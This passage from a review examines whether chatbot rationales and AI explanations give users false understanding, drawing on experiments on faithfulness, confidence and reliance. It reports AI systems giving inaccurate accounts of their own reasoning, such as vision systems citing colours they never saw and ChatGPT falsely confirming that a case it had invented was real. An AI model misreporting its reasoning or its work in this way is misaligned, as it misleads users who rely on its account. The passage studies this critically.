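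One experiment could separate these three causes. One group would see the loan table as Chromik and colleagues drew it, a second would see it without the amounts, and a third would see the amounts with the inputs renamed "A" to "G". A fourth would see the original table in a cramped, hard-to-read layout. Participants would rate how well they understand the way the inputs combine, explain it, rate their understanding again and take a prediction test. Another group would copy out a paragraph instead of explaining. If names are responsible, the first rating should stay about the same without the amounts and fall without the names. If people mistake the summary for the detail, removing the amounts should lower the first rating, even though the amounts for one borrower don't show how inputs combine. If ease is responsible, the cramped layout should lower the first rating but leave predictions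 about as accurate.

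## Chatbot rationales: does a fluent account create false understanding?

Feature bars are calculated from the model they describe, so they would usually change if the lender replaced its model. Readers may still read too much into them. A chatbot's rationale, such as the paragraph in favour of phone contract B, is not calculated from the model's workings.

### How a chatbot writes its reasons

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through its layers, and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces the answer "B" this way. If the user then asks why, the software adds her question to the text and the model writes its explanation by the same process. No separate program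 examines the numbers that led to "B".

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a chatbot's rationale does not explain the model. Programs compute heat maps and Shapley values from the model, while a rationale is only more output. He calls the rationale an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the thing it appears to explain. He says that asking for the answer and the reasons in a single request may change the answer but does not make the reasons better grounded.

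His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT itself whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases.

The argument is conditional, though. Sarkar says that if a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer, its reasons can't reflect that information. In standard language models, each new word depends on internal values computed for all the earlier words, including those of the answer. Some traces of the process are therefore available to the model, although nothing ensures that its explanation reflects them accurately.

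Many chatbots also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the input for every later step, so it can influence the answer. A chatbot that wrote "£72 minus £30 is £42" and then chose B may have used the calculation, or it might have chosen B without it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a rationale is faithful.

### Checking the reasons against the behaviour

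The user could run a crude test by listing the two phone contracts in the opposite order. If the chatbot now picks A and writes an equally confident paragraph in its favour, the first paragraph left out the effect of the order. Researchers run more systematic tests. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, cite earlier work in which altering a model's rationale left its answer unchanged, which should not happen if the answer rests on the rationale.

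Some rationales can't be faithful because they mention things the model never received. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer, and secretly fed them some pictures in greyscale. Asked the season in a photo of a park-like scene, one system answered "summer" for the colour version and "fall" for the greyscale one. Its reason for "fall" was that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had no colour information. Sieker and colleagues think such systems infer a likely colour from the question or the context, such as green for trees. These were specialised systems that had learned to write explanations from examples, not general chatbots, and this example shows that a rationale can be invented but not how often that happens.

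Hong and Roth took a different approach and tested whether rationales help anyone predict a model. They treat this as a special case of faithfulness. They collected answers to yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Each model explained itself in two ways, by writing out its steps before answering or by justifying its answer afterwards. The researchers then altered the questions, for instance by asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Another language model, acting as the judge, had to predict how the first model would answer the altered question, without the explanation and then with it:

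gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average from steps written before the answer and 32 from justifications written after it. A stronger judge, which had less room to improve, gained 15 and 16 points. The explanations therefore contained information about what the models would do next. Surprisingly, the steps were no more useful than the justifications, even though only the steps came early enough to influence the answer.

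But the gains don't show that the explanations were faithful. If a model's explanation includes the fact that laptops did not exist in ancient Greece, a judge can predict that the same model will answer no when asked whether Plato used one. That prediction will be right whether or not the fact produced the model's answer about Aristotle. The judges also had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so some of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to guess. The three models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might do better or worse.

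### Feeling that one understands the model

People often assume that a chatbot's rationale is faithful, meaning that it describes how the chatbot reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nine participants thought ChatGPT's responses included somewhat faithful rationales. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly rejected the idea.

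The human part of Hong and Roth's study shows that such an impression can grow with little change in the ability to predict. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to an altered question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy hardly changed.

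| How the researchers altered the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Changed an assumption behind it | 36% | 40% |
| Had Llama 3.3 write a new version | 58% | 58% |
| Had GPT-3.5 write a new version | 56% | 54% |
| Had GPT-4 write a new version | 46% | 47% |
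| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each row except the last covers 100 questions, so the gains amount to about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve" prediction for both people and language models, but the change for the volunteers ranged from a 2-point loss to a 6-point gain.

Confidence may also have risen because people were considering the questions for a second time. The study had no group that made the predictions twice without an explanation, so it could not test this. However, in the experiments by Meyers et al., people who only rated their understanding twice became slightly less sure of it, though rating one's understanding is a different judgement from rating confidence in a prediction.

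The volunteers' written reasons show that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the new question, and failed when the new question changed a condition they had not addressed. Explanations did harm when a vivid detail seemed to settle the matter. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive story that drew people away from a correct first guess.

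Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured the sense of understanding more directly. Their 128 participants saw seven displays, including heat maps and Shapley charts, once alone and once beside a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about the display, with the order reversed in half of the design. After each display, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's prediction also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01. In an earlier run with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, the understanding rating rose by 0.43.

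GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this text to describe a picture of another model's behaviour, using background notes from the researchers. It was not explaining its own answer, so the text is not strictly a rationale. But the study does show what connected prose adds to a display people can already see.

The largest increase, 0.53 points, came from a heat map over a circuit board, in which yellow marked a suspected defect. The generated text explained that the map shows where the model found something unusual but not why. It also told participants that the factory rejects boards scoring below 90 and that inspectors who used such maps had caught more defects. This information is useful, but it doesn't describe how the model turns a photo into a score. Participants had good reason to raise their ratings if they took "how the model works" to mean what it is for and how to read its output, but not if they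 took it to mean the mechanism.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the display, or may have created an illusion of understanding by making the decision seem more credible. They recommend adding comprehension checks, which their own study lacked. The text gave people much more to read, but they spent only about 5% longer on each page, a difference that could be chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time puzzling over the chart. Fifty-three of the 128 participants failed at least one attention check, but those who passed them all showed about the same rise as the full group.

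### Explanations and apparent competence

Sieker and colleagues asked people about the systems' abilities, not their own understanding, so the results bear on the illusion only indirectly. One group of 80 people saw colour pictures with the systems' answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations. No participant knew that the systems had received some pictures in greyscale. For those pictures, the researchers kept only questions that the systems answered wrongly without colour. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the system could do various things.

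| Rated ability, when the system had no colour | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Identifies shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Identifies materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Is competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

(These are plain averages of the figures for the four combinations of system and picture set.)

The researchers had hoped that explanations would expose the missing colour. If they had, the rating for colours should have stayed the same or fallen while the others rose, but every rating rose. The higher rating for shapes may have been more accurate, since a greyscale picture still shows shapes, but the higher rating for colours was less accurate. If people don't know that the system receives greyscale pictures, an explanation that mentions green trees gives them evidence that it can see green.

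Even so, the ratings stayed low. People could see that the answers were wrong, and the explanations only softened that judgement. The effect might be stronger for questions whose answers users can't check, which are the questions people are most likely to bring to a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Questioning the system

A user who can ask questions might discover what she doesn't understand, as study participants do when they try to explain how a zipper works. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person first decided alone from eleven facts about the applicant, then saw an AI system's prediction with explanations and could change her decision.

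Some participants got the explanations on a dashboard of charts and controls. Others got them through a conversation, where they could ask which features had most influenced the prediction, what smallest change would reverse it, or what would happen if the applicant's details were different. In another version, language model agents ran the conversation, so people could type questions freely and get fuller replies.

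The conversational interface improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, though He and colleagues call the improvements limited. With both kinds of interface, people relied too much on the system, meaning they followed its advice when it was wrong. They did so more when language model agents ran the conversation.

He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may cause the excessive reliance. This is reasonable, but people can follow bad advice without thinking they understand it, just as a patient can take a pill because the doctor is usually right. To test the suggestion, the researchers would need to measure how far people's ratings of their own understanding drop. If the illusion causes the excessive reliance, people whose ratings drop most should then follow fewer of the system's mistakes.

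Other conversational systems have done better. Truss and colleagues mention TalkToModel, which lets people question a model in ordinary language and has improved their performance on objective tasks, but they note that users need to know what to ask. Someone who mistakes a bar for advice has no reason to ask whether it is advice. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built, which interrupts people when they go beyond what a chart contains, is therefore a more promising design than one that waits for questions.

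### Feeling that one understands the subject

A user who asks a chatbot to explain black holes wants to learn about black holes, not about how the language model produced the explanation, so the rationale's faithfulness hardly matters. The danger is that a clear explanation leaves her feeling that she knows more about the subject than she does.

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had 277 people talk to Llama 3.1 about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. Participants were to stop once they felt confident they could explain the topic to someone, or after 15 minutes. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from about 2.4 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. Afterwards they correctly answered 75% of 14 comprehension questions, and 67 to 70% of five questions that required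 them to use what they had learned.

The participants probably learned a lot, but we can't tell how much because they took the test only once. The researchers didn't give a pretest because it might have taught participants something. We also can't say whether a self-rating of 3.7 was too high for someone who gets 75% right, since the two scales have no common unit.

Participants rated their understanding of Quarto higher than their understanding of black holes (3.8 to 4.0 versus 3.5 to 3.7, depending on the chatbot's instructions), but they scored lower on the questions about using what they had learned (60 to 66% versus 74 to 76%). Perhaps a board game feels easy because anyone can follow its rules, and the difficulty appears only when one has to choose a move. But the questions about Quarto may have been harder, and three topics are too few to establish a pattern.

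In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot with 85 participants at European universities. One was a standard chatbot, and the other three offered future-self explanations, contrastive learning and guided hints. Participants used the chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle. Those with the standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least. Future-self explanations took more mental effort and brought perceived understanding closest to actual understanding. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains.

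This experiment is the best evidence here that an ordinary chatbot leaves people overconfident about a subject. But each of its four groups had only about 21 people, so a few unusual students could have shifted a group's average. The experiment also compared chatbots only with one another, so it doesn't show whether students would have been less overconfident after reading a textbook.

Two other studies compared chatbots with search engines, but their findings concern what people learned, not how much they thought they had learned. *Search or Chat?*, a preregistered 2026 study, tested 194 people on debated topics. It found no significant difference in how well people reasoned or expanded their arguments, although chatbot users spent longer with their tool. *Learning by Chatting?*, also from 2026, reports that ChatGPT users scored lower than Google users on a knowledge test, but the difference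 was not significant (*p* = .069). That figure fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about .14, so the result is weak evidence that chatbots teach less.

If people learn about equally well from chatbots and search engines, chatbots create a stronger illusion of understanding only if they leave people more confident. A study like *Search or Chat?* could test this by also measuring the drop in self-rated understanding.

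### Reasons in place of a process

The rationale about the phone contracts lists fees, charges and savings as reasons for preferring B, but the chatbot produced that text by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. If people judge how well they understand a device by how well they know its purpose, as the second view holds, they may judge how well they understand a chatbot by how well they follow the reasons it gives.

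Accepting stated reasons makes sense with people. Sarkar observes that we seldom explain one another's behaviour through psychology or neurology, and that our explanations usually work well enough without it. If a friend says she took the train because the roads were icy, we don't need to know what happened in her brain. The nine participants who took ChatGPT's accounts as somewhat faithful may have been accepting its reasons in the same way.

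No study described here varied this, so the link is an inference. A researcher could vary it by giving everyone the same rationale and adding a disclaimer for half of them, such as the one Sarkar proposes, in which the chatbot states that it can't explain its own behaviour. If people had been confusing reasons with the process, the disclaimer should lower their ratings of how well they understand the chatbot but not their ratings of the phone contracts. If both ratings fell, the disclaimer would merely have made them more cautious.

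### A paragraph that looks finished

On the first view, explanations mislead people partly because they have no definite end. A chatbot's rationale seems to have one, because its steps lead to a conclusion that matches the answer. Wilson and Marsh's students lowered their ratings more when they thought big parts were missing, but a reader would need to know the subject, or the model, to notice what a tidy paragraph leaves out.

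One of Hong and Roth's participants did notice a gap. An explanation had relied on the phrase "if all conditions align", and the new question changed one of the conditions. She wrote that she was no longer sure whether the model would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. The gap had been there from the start, but she noticed it only when she saw a new case, much as people notice gaps in their understanding of a zipper when they face Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic question.

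A conversation has no fixed end, so the user decides when to stop. Fichtel and colleagues told participants to stop when they felt able to explain the topic, but research on the illusion has shown that this feeling is unreliable. They also instructed some of the chatbots to check what users understood and adjust to it. These conversations lasted about a minute longer, and users sent 9.3 messages on average instead of 8.2, but the two groups gave similar ratings of their own understanding and had similar test scores.

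None of these experiments varied how complete an explanation looked while keeping its content the same, so the influence of a neat ending is also an inference. An experiment could test it by cutting the final sentence from a rationale, or by adding a list that names the steps the chatbot left out but doesn't explain them.

### Reading instead of explaining

In the standard procedure, people discover how little they know when they have to write the explanation themselves. A chatbot writes it for them, so a user could spend years asking for explanations without ever having to produce one. She would then have even less experience of failing than the owner of the warm refrigerator.

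Eleftheriou and colleagues compared a standard chatbot with modes that were all meant to slow students down and make them think. Students' confidence was closest to their knowledge in one of the more effortful modes. The result is good evidence that the way a chatbot explains affects overconfidence. It doesn't isolate the effect of explaining something oneself, because the modes differed in several ways at once and the researchers designed them to support reflection in general.

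In the version where the chatbot encouraged people to take part, Fichtel and colleagues found that those who did more of the explaining scored slightly higher on the comprehension test (Kendall's τ = 0.16). Explaining may have taught them something, as older research on students who explain material to themselves would suggest. But people who already knew more would also have had more to say.

To separate the two, an experimenter could randomly assign users either to read a chatbot's explanation or to write their own first and then read the chatbot's. Both groups would read the same text. If receiving explanations feeds the illusion, those who only read should rate their understanding higher without doing better on the test. The experimenter could also measure how much explaining alone lowered the writers' ratings before they read the chatbot's text.

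### Smooth prose

Chatbots write clearly and confidently. On the third view, readers may mistake the ease of reading clear prose for understanding. This is the most popular explanation of why chatbots mislead people, but it has little direct support.

*Irresponsible Counselors*, a 2026 essay on people who turn to chatbots for advice, argues that a model's fluency, confident tone and examples close to the user's own experience together produce overconfidence. It bases this on Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, saying that people's confidence "collapses" when they have to explain. Confidence fell by about half a standard deviation on average, which is sizeable but not a collapse, and none of those experiments varied how well anything was written.

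*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) warns that the linguistic sophistication of language models could strengthen the illusion, citing He and colleagues, who found that people relied on the loan system more when language model agents ran the conversation. The researchers suggest that the agents' more fluent writing made the explanations more plausible. But the agents also let people ask whatever they liked, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of fluency. It also measured reliance rather than people's sense that they could explain the model.

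The text in the study by Truss and colleagues has the same problem. Adding it raised people's ratings, but a text adds information as well as fluency. A cleaner experiment would give everyone a rationale with the same facts in the same order, written smoothly in one version and in long, awkward sentences in the other. Cardwell and colleagues' photos raised ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and reliably detecting an effect of similar size would take well over two hundred people per version.

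If false understanding came from fluency alone, a wrong rationale should be about as convincing as an equally well-written right one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer found something similar for physics videos. The nearest evidence for chatbots is the study with the invented green trees, in which explanations of wrong answers made the systems look more capable.

### Knowledge within reach

Chatbots give people constant access to answers to almost any question. Sloman and Rabb's experiments and the internet search studies suggest that such access raises people's ratings of their own understanding. A chatbot should have at least as strong an effect, because it also puts the answer together, so the user has less chance to notice which parts came from her.

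The students Eleftheriou and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that felt like asking a more knowledgeable version of themselves. One said that using it would be "like I'm talking to myself but myself that knows a lot more". Such a tool would be comfortable to use, but it might also blur the line between what the student knows and what the tool knows. However, people judged their own understanding best in the mode named after a future self, so this design doesn't have to make them overconfident. The effort that mode demanded may have mattered more than the voice it imitated.

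Experiments that compare chatbots with search engines vary the source of knowledge, but participants have easy access to both sources, and the reported outcomes concern learning. The link between access to a chatbot and the illusion of understanding is therefore still an inference from studies of invented phenomena and web searches. Sloman and Rabb's secret explanations suggest a way to test it. After a conversation with a chatbot about black holes, half the participants would learn that the chatbot will stay available for the rest of the session, and the other half that it has been permanently switched off. Everyone would then rate how well they could explain black holes on their own. Both groups would have read the same kind of text and had the same practice at asking questions, so only access could explain higher ratings in the first group.
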